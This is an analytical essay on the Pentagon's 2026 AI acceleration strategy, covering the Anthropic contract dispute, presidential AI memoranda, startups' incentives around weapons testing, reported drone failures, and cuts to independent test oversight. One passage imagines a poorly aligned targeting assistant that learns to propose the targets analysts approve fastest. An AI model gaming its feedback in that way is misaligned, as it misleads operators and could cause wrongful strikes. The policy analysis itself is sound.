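On January 9, 2026, the Pentagon issued three coordinated memoranda on AI, data and innovation. *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains them to contractors. The AI strategy of the Department of War (2026) is a six-page memo from Hegseth to senior leaders. He told them to make the military an "AI-first" force by redesigning each task the way people would have designed it if today's AI had existed at the time.

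Hegseth began with seven projects:

- **Swarm Forge** brings combat units and technology companies together to try new ways of fighting with and against AI.
- **Agent Network** develops AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, to help manage battles, from planning a campaign to striking a target.
- **Ender's Foundry** builds better simulations of war.
- **Open Arsenal** aims to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years".
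- **Project Grant** is supposed to make deterrence more dynamic, though the memo barely explains how.
- **GenAI.mil** gives leading commercial AI models to the department's three million civilian and military staff.
- **Enterprise Agents** builds AI agents for office work.

Each project has a single leader, who reports progress monthly and had six months to give a first demonstration. The memo also gives orders to the whole department. Offices that refuse to share data with the Pentagon's AI office must justify the refusal within seven days. Suppliers should be able to deliver their newest models within 30 days of public release, and officials must treat this as a main criterion when choosing models. Military exercises that make no serious use of AI may lose funding.

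The memo also created a "Barrier Removal Board", set up by the under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael. It meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. Hegseth's list of "blockers" includes contracting, security approvals, data sharing, and testing and certification. The board can't waive the operational testing that the law requires for major weapons. But most of the Pentagon's AI policy is internal rules, including Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, and many AI products are too small or too loosely connected to weapons for the testing law to cover. A waiver could therefore matter more for a program that summarizes intelligence than for a new missile.

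In the memo's most quoted sentence, Hegseth told the department to accept that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". AI researchers use "alignment" for how well a system's goals and behavior match what people intend. For example, a poorly aligned targeting assistant might learn to propose the targets that analysts approve fastest rather than the ones that matter most. Hegseth may have meant this, but he did not define the word. The sentence is in a paragraph about deployment speed, and elsewhere in the memo he uses "aligned" for plans and policies that agree with one another, so he could instead have been telling offices not to wait until all their rules and systems fit together.

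Hegseth probably meant it loosely and had both in mind. On this reading, the Pentagon should field AI that doesn't yet work quite as intended and correct it in use. This would fit his instruction to collect user feedback within days and send out frequent updates. The approach makes sense for software that drafts supply orders, since someone can usually reverse a mistake. It is much riskier for software that proposes targets. Hegseth did not distinguish between the two or set a minimum level of reliability for either.

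The White House had been more cautious six months earlier. In the AI Action Plan, which Hegseth cites as his guide, the administration wrote that experts often can't explain why a model gives a particular answer, and that this can make advanced AI hard to use in defense. It proposed a program under DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to study how to understand and control AI systems. According to MeriTalk, the plan's section on the Pentagon also requires the military's use of AI to be "secure and reliable".

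Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* argues that the Pentagon now measures success by how fast it adopts technology rather than how well it works. This is mostly right. Hegseth asked for measures of deployment speed, cycle time and use, and for a ranking of projects by "speed and impact". He also asked for measures of each system's effect on its mission, which could reveal a product that doesn't work, but he did not ask for error counts.

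In the memo, Hegseth also called for AI models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" and gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. This brought the Pentagon into conflict with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

### The Anthropic dispute

Claude was the first of the most advanced AI models to run on highly restricted, classified government networks. Vincent (2026) recounts in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* that it was deployed there through a partnership between Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon Web Services. Anthropic's contract terms barred using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that attack targets without human intervention. In early 2026, the Pentagon demanded permission to use the models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused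 to drop either limit, and negotiations failed.

Hegseth designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk to national security" in February, and the company sued. Vincent explains that the Pentagon normally uses this label for companies linked to foreign adversaries, and that in practice it stops defense contractors from doing business with the designated company.

The Pentagon can argue that laws and elected leaders, not suppliers, should decide how the military operates. If every supplier wrote its own list of forbidden missions, commanders would have to check each plan against several companies' policies, and disagreements about what a term covers could arise during a war. Courts and Congress can also enforce existing laws on domestic surveillance and the use of weapons.

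One can argue in Anthropic's favor that a lawful use may still be unwise, especially when the technology is newer than the law. A developer may also know better than its customers where its model fails. Companies can normally refuse to sell on terms they dislike, and the customer can buy elsewhere. The Pentagon went further by designating Anthropic, which also affected the company's sales to other defense contractors.

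The courts have disagreed. In the summer a federal judge in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic, calling the Pentagon's actions troubling and retaliatory. In September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled 2 to 1 for the Pentagon in a parallel case. Seventeen former national security officials asked the full appeals court on October 20 to rehear that case. They wrote that Congress had given that court sole authority over such designations, so the ruling would apply to every defense contractor.

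The former officials called the security rationale a pretext because the Pentagon had announced the penalty on social media before producing a formal justification. They also wrote that the Pentagon had never explained why it needed the ability to carry out mass domestic surveillance. Their brief describes the group as bipartisan, but the group's best-known members, Avril Haines, Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan, all served Democratic presidents. Their point about the order of events doesn't depend on their politics. Two of the three judges on the panel still sided with the Pentagon.

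After its break with Anthropic, the Pentagon turned to other suppliers. It had already planned to put Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, on its networks, according to *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026). Reflection AI was the only small company among those that agreed in the spring to provide AI on classified networks. It develops open models, which suit a customer who fears losing access because the customer can keep a copy and run it on its own computers. But Reflection is a general AI developer, not a defense startup, and the Pentagon had wanted several suppliers in any case.

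The defense startups' leaders tended to side with the Pentagon. Palmer Luckey, Anduril's founder, argued that elected leaders, not corporate executives, should set the rules for the military, and Sankar said in March that working with the Pentagon was in the national interest. Neither is known to have asked for the designation. It also inconvenienced Palantir, which had helped bring Claude onto classified networks and would now need other models for its military customers. The investors had money on both sides. Founders Fund, which backs Palantir and Anduril, had also invested in Anthropic, while a16z had invested in OpenAI and xAI.

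### The presidential memoranda of 2024 and 2026

President Biden had set the previous policy in October 2024 in National Security Memorandum 25, which directed the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster while managing its risks. A companion framework banned some uses, such as removing people from decisions to launch nuclear weapons, and required safeguards for others that could do serious harm. Developers could volunteer their most advanced models for testing by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency.

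Trump rescinded both documents on June 5, 2026, and set out his own policy in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Its best-known provision requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval.

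The rule about changes is useful for safety, because a test is of little use if the supplier later replaces the tested model. But a supplier who finds a dangerous fault may also need permission before fixing it. And the Pentagon can hardly install new models within 30 days, as Hegseth wants, unless officials approve changes very quickly. The rule covers defense startups as well as the large AI developers. The Pentagon would have to make sure that Palantir couldn't switch off the Maven Smart System.

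The memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. This includes their work as subcontractors. An agency head can grant exceptions for up to a year and must report each one to two of the president's advisers within 30 days. Many readers see the provision as a response to Anthropic. The law firm Crowell & Moring warned contractors about the provision in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026).

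The scope of the termination rule is unclear. Trump wrote that no company may be able to "prevent use of" a system, which could mean a technical switch, a contract term or both, but he did not explicitly forbid suppliers to limit the use of their products. The policies also ban unlawful surveillance and require AI to be reliable, so an agency could in principle use the same rule against a supplier whose products kept failing.

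Trump also gave agencies several duties on testing:

- They must test AI systems and make sure they are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's "internal behavior" to pursue given objectives, which is close to what researchers call alignment. Controllability means being able to monitor a system and correct it.
- The Pentagon, working through the National Security Agency, and the director of national intelligence had 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI.
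- White House officials and several agencies had to plan a test range for national security uses of AI, if Congress provides the money.
- Agencies must give priority to research on making AI reliable and controllable.

These duties are more demanding than anything in Hegseth's January strategy. However, the memorandum does not specify how reliable a system must be, and the government may keep some testing methods secret.

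Reactions to the White House's national security memorandum on AI varied widely. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes it as a "decisive shift" from prioritizing governance to prioritizing speed. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the memorandum's updated policies and hiring plans in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center accused the administration of paying "lip service" to civil liberties in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

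*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, contains assessments by two former officials, Nguyen and Horowitz. Vinh Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, starts from the government's dependence on technology it doesn't own and couldn't build. He thinks the memorandum is an attempt to gain leverage over the companies that supply it. The government offers them contracts and help with security, threatens to end the contracts of those that keep control over fielded systems, and buys from several rivals so that none becomes indispensable. In his view, this approach requires both speed and safeguards. He notes that it moves testing from a voluntary civilian program into the national security agencies and their contracts.

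The government has now asserted control over deployed systems, but Nguyen thinks the Anthropic dispute left open whether the developer, the president, the courts or Congress decides the limits on their use. He wants Congress to write the main safeguards into law, including the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance.

Michael Horowitz, who ran a Pentagon office on emerging technology policy, finds "more continuity than change". Experts from both parties have supported holding commanders responsible for how they use AI for years, and he considers the order to revise Directive 3000.09 common sense. He worries most about whether the administration will follow its own rules, since it has often treated limits on presidential power as optional. He also asks how the country benefits from losing access to one of the world's leading AI companies.

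Horowitz is right about continuity in the general principles, since Biden also wanted faster adoption, human accountability and more testing. The case is weaker for the detailed rules, because Trump withdrew the 2024 list of banned uses and gave agencies 90 days to write much of the replacement. Until agencies issue those policies, nobody can say whether the safeguards have become weaker or have only moved into agency policy.

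### Who shaped the strategy

The influence of defense startups explains little of the push for AI adoption, since Biden wanted adoption too. Trump ordered the action plan in his first week, before the companies had submitted their comments. The Pentagon's announcement, *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, describes the January strategy as "mandated by President Trump". Annett and Giordano give much of the credit for the military side to Emil Michael, who had complained that the Pentagon used too little AI.

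The January memo contains ideas that startups like. Hegseth prefers competition among small teams to central planning, and Sankar had attacked the Pentagon's habit of planning years ahead. Hegseth also told program managers to insist on open interfaces, so that other companies can connect their products without the prime contractor's help. This could help newcomers replace parts of a prime's system, but Congress had already required such designs for major weapons in 2016, and open interfaces also make Palantir's software easier to replace. Hegseth's order for agencies to accept one another's security approvals resembles a request in Palantir's comments, but many other organizations had made the same request.

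The large AI developers gained more directly. Three million potential users and a preference for the newest models are very valuable to companies such as Google and OpenAI. But "any lawful use" language takes away their power to set limits by contract, and they probably did not ask for it. Palantir did not ask for it either in its comments on the action plan. It requested strong privacy protections and the ability for people to intervene in what AI systems do.

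White House staff and industry overlap somewhat, as Kratsios's and Sacks's ties to defense startups show. Their experience may have shaped what they considered obvious, and comparing comments with policies would not reveal this. Officials without such ties might have written a plan with more restrictions on AI developers, but they would probably still have told the Pentagon to adopt AI quickly, as Biden's officials did in 2024.

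## What the companies' business model does to testing

The Pentagon's AI strategy now favors speed, and so do the startups' investors, whose funds have to pay out within about ten years. Testing takes time, which gives the companies' owners a financial reason to keep it short. But a bad product can lose them orders, so they also have a reason to test thoroughly.

### What a delay costs

Suppose a startup will earn $100 million in profit from a contract, paid in one sum on delivery, and its investors require a return of 25 percent a year. If a test delays delivery by two years, the present value of that profit falls by 36 percent, to $64 million ($100 million ÷ 1.25²).

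This case is illustrative, since real contracts usually pay in stages, but the rate of 25 percent a year is realistic. Most venture capital funds aim for three to five times their money, according to Elke Schwarz's *From blitzkrieg to blitzscaling* (2025), a paper on venture capital's influence on the military. At 25 percent a year, an investment triples in about five years and grows fivefold in just over seven.

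A company with more patient shareholders loses less. The table compares the startup with a contractor whose shareholders require 8 percent.

| Delay | Value lost at 25% a year | Value lost at 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 5% | 2% |
| 1 year | 20% | 7% |
| 2 years | 36% | 14% |

Many tests take weeks or months, so the loss is often closer to the top row. The calculation also leaves out the effect on fundraising. According to Schwarz, startups raise money every 12 to 18 months and have to show growth each time. A long test can leave a company with nothing new to show when it next needs cash.

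Whether a company profits from skipping a test also depends on what a failure would cost it. Suppose a fault would cost the company $200 million in repairs and lost orders, and a two-year test would certainly catch it. Skipping the test saves $36 million, so the company gains by skipping it unless the chance of a fault is above 18 percent. For a three-month test, the threshold is about 3 percent. Neither calculation includes the soldiers or civilians a faulty weapon might kill, except where their deaths cost the company money, so a buyer can't leave the decision to even an honest seller.

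### Pressure in the other direction

A company that fails on a contract can lose it to a rival. Toh and Ayoub write that the Army gave the work on its augmented-reality headset to Anduril after Microsoft failed with it.

Fixed prices also encourage care, because the company normally pays for any work it has to redo before delivery. After delivery, the warranty determines who pays for repairs. Anduril also develops products at its own expense, and said in a statement to the House Select Committee on the CCP, which studies competition with China's Communist Party, that it was "spending our own money". A company in that position wants to find faults early, when they are cheap to fix.

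Some purchases now depend directly on a trial. Anduril's chief executive, Brian Schimpf, asked Congress to replace evaluations on paper with "bake-offs" between real products that end in a meaningful award (Schimpf, 2023, *Statement of Brian Schimpf*). The Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program now works much like this. It announced the winners of its second "Gauntlet" in September 2026 and planned to buy about 60,000 drones from them (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*).

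Anduril asked for more competitive testing, and the policy matches its request. This is weak evidence that the request influenced the policy, since the military held fly-offs between competing aircraft long before Anduril existed. A contest also only ranks the drones against each other, so the winner may still not be good enough.

### Two kinds of test

A company's engineers test a product to improve it. They choose the conditions, expect failures, change the design and try again. An independent test, such as the operational testing the law requires for major weapons, helps a buyer decide whether to field a finished version. The people who run it report to the buyer and don't work for the maker.

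A company can run thousands of its own tests without establishing whether its product will work for the buyer, partly because each repair creates a new version with a short test record. If engineers change a drone's software after a crash, one successful flight is weak evidence that the change worked, since a drone that crashes half the time has an even chance of completing it. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than one flight in ten will fail, testers need 29 successful flights in a row, all with the same version and in similar conditions. Even then, testers can learn little from flights in clear skies over California about how the drone will perform under jamming in Ukraine.

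The company also decides which results to publish. Anduril told Reuters that its Altius drone had flown "more than 2,000 hours" in tests, demonstrations and deployments, but gave no details of the results. The reporters could not determine how many test flights had failed (*U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*).

### The Navy's drone boats

In May 2025 the Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats that relied on Lattice, Anduril's autonomy software. The boats rejected their inputs and idled, which endangered other vessels, and crews spent the night towing them to shore. The Wall Street Journal reported this that November, in an article excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*. According to Keegan's summary of the article, *WSJ*, more than a dozen boats shut down.

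In a follow-up report, four sailors complained of security and safety violations and wrote that Anduril's representatives had misguided the military. They warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone immediately corrected and checked the software configuration. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. According to Martin Chomsky in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, Anduril blamed a software fault that it fixed before testing resumed, and said that large exercises combining many systems are the right place to find such faults.

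Anduril's reply addresses the fault, and stopping may even have been the safest thing for a malfunctioning boat to do. But the reply doesn't address the sailors' complaint about the company's representatives. A military that relies on a supplier's staff to explain a system's limits can't judge the danger well if the staff explain those limits badly.

Other companies besides Anduril also had problems. In July 2025 a drone boat stalled during a Navy test off California. While officials tried to fix a software glitch, a second drone boat hit it, vaulted over its deck and crashed back into the water. Saronic had built one of the boats and its rival BlackSea had built the other, Reuters reported. In another Navy test weeks earlier, the captain of a support boat went overboard.

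### Crashes in tests and drones in Ukraine

In November 2025 a military plane released an Altius over Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, and the drone nosedived 8,000 feet into the ground. A second Altius spiraled to the ground in another test soon afterward. Reuters learned of both crashes from an Air Force test summary. Anduril called such incidents "isolated examples" among hundreds of tests.

On the day of the Air Force demonstration, the Pentagon announced another purchase of Altius drones, worth up to $50 million. The timing shows that a failed test doesn't necessarily delay an order, but not that officials ignored the crashes. They had presumably decided on the purchase earlier, and the contract was partly for testing and training.

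Ghost X, Anduril's small helicopter drone, spun out of control and crashed near soldiers during an Army exercise in Germany in January 2025. Anduril blamed a rotor problem, which it said it had fixed. An Army spokesman said Ghost X performed strongly in cold, in heat and at high altitude but needed better power management in extreme cold. According to Anduril, one brigade flew it on nearly 400 sorties and did "300 percent" better against the opposing force than units without it. That figure means little unless we know how success was measured and whether the units were otherwise alike.

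Combat in Ukraine was a much harder test because Anduril did not control the conditions or the users. The company sent about 40 of the original Ghost drones early in the war. The drones struggled against Russian jamming, and Ukrainian soldiers were frustrated with them, four people familiar with the matter told Reuters. Anduril said everyone had trouble with jamming at first. It redesigned the drone as the Ghost X, which it delivered to the front in December 2023.

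Accounts conflict on how well Anduril's Altius drones have performed in Ukraine. Anduril sent about 100 there in 2023, and the Wall Street Journal reported that they were vulnerable to jamming and that Ukraine withdrew them from the battlefield. Palmer Luckey, Anduril's founder, said in March 2025 that Altius drones had destroyed Russian targets worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Britain announced a £30 million contract that month to send more, and its defense ministry later said the Ukrainian Navy was satisfied with them. Both accounts could be true, since the British drones were for use in the Black Sea, where conditions differ from those at the front. Ukraine's armed forces declined to comment.

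Other American startups' drones were also easy to jam with fairly basic techniques, according to Toh and Ayoub. A Ukrainian minister said that 96 percent of the million drones his country sent to the front in 2024 were Ukrainian-made, though price and supply probably explain part of that. Soldiers in Ukraine disliked a product and its maker improved it, which is how the companies' defenders say market pressure should work. But the soldiers found the faults during a war, and independent testing is supposed to find them before then.

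The difference between the two kinds of test also matters when counting crashes. Shield AI's V-BAT drone crashed 50 times in 18 months, according to Reuters findings relayed by the blog Live in the Future. Shield AI replied that customers had experienced only 10 "operational mishaps" since early 2025. If most of the other crashes happened in the company's own tests, they are weaker evidence of the risk to users. The blog calculates that V-BAT crashes 173 times as often as the Reaper, a much larger Air Force drone, but it counts all 50 crashes, so the comparison may mix development flights with ordinary missions.

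### The Army's command network

In 2025 the Army gave Anduril a $100 million contract to build a prototype of Next Generation Command and Control, a network that connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. Anduril's partners included Palantir and Microsoft. Anduril said it had a version working in a battlefield test within eight weeks.

On September 5, Gabriele Chiulli, an Army technology official responsible for authorizing Anduril and Palantir's prototype battlefield communication system, wrote in an internal memo that the Army should treat it as "very high risk". Any authorized user could open every application and all the data, regardless of clearance, and the system kept no log of what users did. The Army had not checked the security of outside applications running on it. One had 25 serious weaknesses in its code, and three others had more than 200 each that still needed assessment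 (BNN Bloomberg, *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*, 2025).

Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot" and said it had already dealt with the concerns. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. Chiulli's supervisor said the memo was part of a process that helped the Army find and reduce security risks. Breaking Defense obtained the memo first. Pomerleau reported in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* that the Army had reduced several of the risks.

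The review is a good example of an effective independent check. Chiulli worked for the buyer and looked for faults that a firing exercise might never reveal. In one such exercise in Colorado, soldiers fired 26 howitzer missions with the new system. Anduril said they fired in seconds, while crews using the old equipment struggled with delays. But a network that fast could still let unauthorized people read classified data.

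Luckey said the solution was to turn on existing Lattice features that the first prototype lacked, according to Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time* (2025). If he is right, the problems were easy to fix, but the prototype was also missing some of the controls that a usable system needs, so the eight-week figure makes the work look faster than it was.

Palantir's shares fell more than 7 percent on the day Reuters reported on the memo. A fall like that gives a listed company a reason to prevent faults, but also to keep test results private.

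### Results in 2026

Anduril's best results have come from the YFQ-44A, its drone for flying alongside crewed fighters. Before the first flight, the company said that making the aircraft semiautonomous from the start would let it "leapfrog" parts of the testing process (Losey, *Anduril nears first drone wingman flight, promises early autonomy*, 2025). In a live-fire test the following summer, the drone found a simulated target and launched an AIM-120 missile under human supervision (OECD, *US Air Force Tests AI-Enabled Drone in Live Missile Launch*, 2026). By September 2026 it had flown alongside F-35 fighters, but Anduril was still working toward demonstrating true teamwork between the two (Newdick, *Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s*, 2026).

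The Air Force had already ordered production in June. It kept some protection against a software failure by having six other companies compete to develop the autonomy software, according to *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen* (Novelly, 2026). Janes reports that an Air Force unit also flies the drone to work out tactics, so people outside the company are learning how it behaves too. Startups did not invent the practice of buying before testing is complete, since Lockheed Martin delivered hundreds of F-35s before that aircraft finished its operational testing.

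Lattice also did well in Lanternfish, a multinational naval exercise. The press release *Anduril Tracks Underwater Threats at US Navy Lanternfish Exercise* (Seapower, 2026) says that Anduril's seabed sensors repeatedly detected an underwater drone and that Lattice passed the drone's track to a Navy operator within seconds. A success rate that includes missed detections and false alarms would be more informative. *What's unique about Northcom's Falcon Peak 26.2 counter-drone exercise* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in September Northern Command, which defends North America, used the software in a counter-drone exercise at a desert test range.

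That month, an Anduril Dive-LD underwater drone also broke down while surveying waters near the Strait of Hormuz and drifted for more than a day before Iran took it. A US Central Command spokesman said the drone was an older model and had collected no sensitive data (Vincent 2026, *U.S. military's Anduril Dive-LD drone was 'dead in the water'*). Anduril did not immediately comment. One breakdown is weak evidence of a product's reliability unless the number of successful missions is also public.

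In June, a rocket motor exploded at Anduril's Mississippi factory. Nobody was hurt, and the explosion had nothing to do with AI. *Anduril rocket motor explodes at Mississippi test site* (Popa, 2026) reports that the company confirmed the explosion only after WIRED asked about it. Anduril then published photographs of the damage and called the failure routine. An AI failure would be easier to hide than a large explosion, because a targeting program that picks the wrong building in a private test leaves nothing for a reporter to notice.

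### What Anduril and Palantir want from testing

"We do fail … a lot," Anduril wrote in a late 2025 essay, "How Defense Technology Actually Gets Built", which Defense Tech Signals' *The Arsenal Isn’t Ready Yet* discusses. The company said that more than 200 engineers at six sites run thousands of tests a year, that failures are essential to this work, and that critics had picked out a handful of them without context. It also argued that a weapon that is 85 percent right and available now is far better than a perfect one that arrives too late.

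Sankar's coauthor, Madeline Hart, also defends testing to failure in *Yes, Blowing Shit Up Is How We Build*, arguing that it helped the United States build better weapons than the Soviet Union. The Daily Wire's *Crashed Drones From Defense Startup Highlight American Ingenuity, Not Failure* adds the example of CORONA, a spy satellite program that failed 12 times before it returned any film.

They are right that a crash on a test range is not a scandal, and a company that never had one would probably be testing too gently. But the government ran CORONA itself and saw every failure, so the example supports frequent testing, not letting a supplier decide when a product is ready. Whether 85 percent is good enough also depends on what the missing 15 percent is. A drone with 85 percent of the desired range may still be very useful, but a system that identifies 85 percent of targets correctly could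 kill many people by mistake.

Palantir made its clearest public requests on evaluation in its comments on the national AI plan, where it asked for trained government testers and testbeds. Testing on agencies' own data could reveal faults that a general test would miss, and trained officials would depend less on what suppliers tell them. Testbeds would also help Palantir show its software to more agencies. Whether the testbeds gave buyers an independent judgment would depend on who set the tests, who could see the results, and whether officials could reject a product that failed.

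### Companies that sell evaluation

Scale AI makes money from testing AI models. In February 2024 it announced a contract with the Pentagon's AI office to develop ways of evaluating large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, for military use. Part of the work was to write test questions with good answers, some of them from people with military expertise, and keep these from developers so that no model could learn them in advance. A year later the US AI Safety Institute, a government body since renamed, chose Scale as its first outside evaluator of AI models. Developers could choose whether to have their models tested and whether to share the results with the government.

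A company that sells tests makes more money when governments require more of them, so on that point its interests align with safety. Its reputation would also suffer if a model it approved failed badly.

But Scale also sells products that themselves need evaluation. In November 2024 it released Defense Llama, a version of Meta's Llama model adapted for military users, and in March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit chose Scale to lead Thunderforge, a project to use AI agents in military planning. Scale also sells training data to developers whose models it might test. In June 2025 Meta bought 49 percent of Scale and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang. A harsh evaluation by Scale could therefore hurt a customer, a large shareholder or one of its own products, though none of this proves that Scale has ever softened a result.

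The danger from this conflict of interest depends heavily on who pays the evaluator and who chooses it. If the Pentagon pays Scale to test another company's model, the Pentagon wants to know about the model's faults. If a developer pays and can choose among evaluators, a lenient one may win more business, a problem that credit rating agencies had before the 2008 financial crisis. The Pentagon could reduce the conflict and still use Scale's skills by choosing the evaluator itself, barring it from testing its own or its owners' models, and having someone else repeat a sample of the tests.

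### Venture capital and military norms

Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, thinks venture capital affects more than the companies it funds. In her account, funds exist to produce growth, so startups learn to overpromise, accept mistakes and expand before rivals can. Investors call this "blitzscaling". The military moves too slowly for this, she argues, so investors try to change it through lobbying, legislation and myths about heroic founders. The risks fall partly on people whom the new weapons might hit by mistake.

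She quotes Kathleen Hicks, President Biden's deputy defense secretary, who said at an event organized by Andreessen Horowitz that "moving fast and breaking things is necessary to win wars", as long as nobody broke the law or violated the Constitution. Hicks had adopted Silicon Valley's language, but investors hadn't necessarily persuaded her, since Pentagon leaders of both parties already wanted to move faster because of China.

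The trials support Schwarz's account of the companies better than her account of the military. Anduril advertised a working command network before the Army had checked its security, and described its drones as battle-ready while some were struggling in Ukraine. But the four sailors and Chiulli worked for the military, and they applied its older standards firmly, which embarrassed a favored supplier. Those standards still held in parts of the Navy and Army, at least in 2025. The trials also can't show that venture money made the products worse. That would require comparable figures from the primes, and some of their weapons have failed badly in tests too.

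### Older safety standards

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, focus on who decides how much risk is acceptable. They begin with Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped develop formal risk analysis during the Cold War. Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Engineers could estimate whether a reactor met such a limit, but he thought that in a democracy the public and its representatives should set it.

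Khlaaf and Myers West argue that because no democratic body has set risk limits for AI, companies and AI safety organizations set their own, and use the race with China to justify looser ones. AI developers have also redefined established terms. In traditional engineering, safety means that a system doesn't harm its surroundings, but AI developers often use the word for how well a model follows human intentions or scores on a set of questions. The military has a standard, MIL-STD-882, for identifying hazards and deciding which risks are acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West want AI in weapons to meet established limits of that kind.

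Their main targets are the developers of general-purpose models, so most of the drone trials don't test the argument directly. A failed rotor or a stopped boat is an ordinary engineering problem that older standards already cover. The Army memo even counts somewhat against them, because Chiulli judged a new AI-era network by familiar rules about access, logging and code, and the network failed.

The argument fits language models better. Suppose a model answers 99 percent of an evaluator's questions correctly. If it sorts 10,000 vehicles into military and civilian with the same accuracy, it will get 100 wrong, and the evaluator can't tell from the score whether 100 is too many or whether the mistakes are buses. Hegseth set no limit on errors when he told the Pentagon in January 2026 to accept the risks of "imperfect alignment". Scale's work for the Pentagon could measure how often a model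 is wrong, but someone in government would still have to decide what error rate is acceptable.

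## Independent testing and the rules for autonomous weapons

The Pentagon has an office that independently checks weapons tests, and a directive on how much a weapon may do without human involvement. In 2025 the Trump administration cut the office's staff by about half, and in 2026 it ordered a revision of the directive. Both decisions could help defense startups field products sooner, but no startup is publicly known to have asked for either.

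### What the testing office does

Until the 1980s, each military service tested the weapons it wanted to buy and judged the results itself. Officers who had spent years promoting a weapon had little reason to look for its faults. In 1983, after complaints that weapons didn't work as promised, Congress created the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. The president appoints the director, who reports to both Congress and the defense secretary.

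The military services run most of the tests. The testing office approves their test plans for the weapons it oversees, watches the trials and writes its own assessment. These checks are useful whether the weapon is a startup's drone or a prime contractor's fighter jet, because a service may be reluctant to fail a weapon it has championed.

The office oversees the most expensive weapons, called major defense acquisition programs, and its director can add others to an oversight list. Many products from startups cost too little to qualify automatically. The services can also buy through the "middle tier of acquisition", a faster route that Congress created in the fiscal 2016 defense act for products they can prototype or field within about five years. Staff of the testing office told GAO, Congress's auditor, that the services could use this route to avoid some operational and live-fire tests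 (*Weapon Systems Testing*, 2026). Live-fire tests show how a weapon or vehicle holds up when shot at. The staff were describing a possibility rather than a case they had found, but GAO still suggested that Congress consider whether to explicitly require oversight of middle-tier programs.

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires realistic operational testing of autonomous weapons under every purchasing route, including the faster one, whether or not the weapon is on the oversight list. But if the weapon isn't on the list, the service that wants it also judges how well it performed in the tests. Congress was trying to end that arrangement in 1983.

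### The May 2025 cuts

On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the testing office to eliminate any work that the law didn't require or that duplicated work done elsewhere. He cut its staff from 94 people to about 46 and ended its contractor support. The Pentagon expected to save $300 million a year.

There is a reasonable case for some of these changes. The services have their own test organizations, so the office's reviewers often go over work that other officials have already checked, and every extra review takes time. GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes.

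GAO also found that they had reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests. The table shows how many civilian posts the office was allowed to fill.

| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
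| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

These figures count authorized posts and leave out military staff, so they don't match the 94 and 46 people in Hegseth's plan. By January 2026 the office had regained 15 of the 59 lost posts. The cyber program got back four of its five lost posts, while the land warfare group, which had been the largest, got back one of its 15.

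The office also oversees fewer programs, down from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. GAO attributes this 35 percent drop to several factors, not only the cuts. Even so, the remaining staff have more to do. The four groups that cover air, naval, space and land weapons had 62 civilian posts before the cuts, or about four programs per post. In January 2026 they had 28 posts, or about six programs per post.

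Staff told GAO that they now had too many programs, or programs in fields they didn't know well, and that this made troops more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults. People who have just lost half their colleagues may exaggerate the damage, but some of the problems GAO found don't depend on their judgment. A stop-work order on a support contract disrupted the office's access to test data for about two months, because a contractor, the Institute for Defense Analyses, manages the database. The office also lost some of the secure rooms its staff need for classified programs.

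Nobody has publicly linked a weapon's failure to the cuts. Such a case may take years to appear, since many of the weapons being tested in 2025 haven't reached the troops. A smaller office will document fewer faults, so a decline in reported problems would not mean that weapons had improved.

### Whether startups caused the cuts

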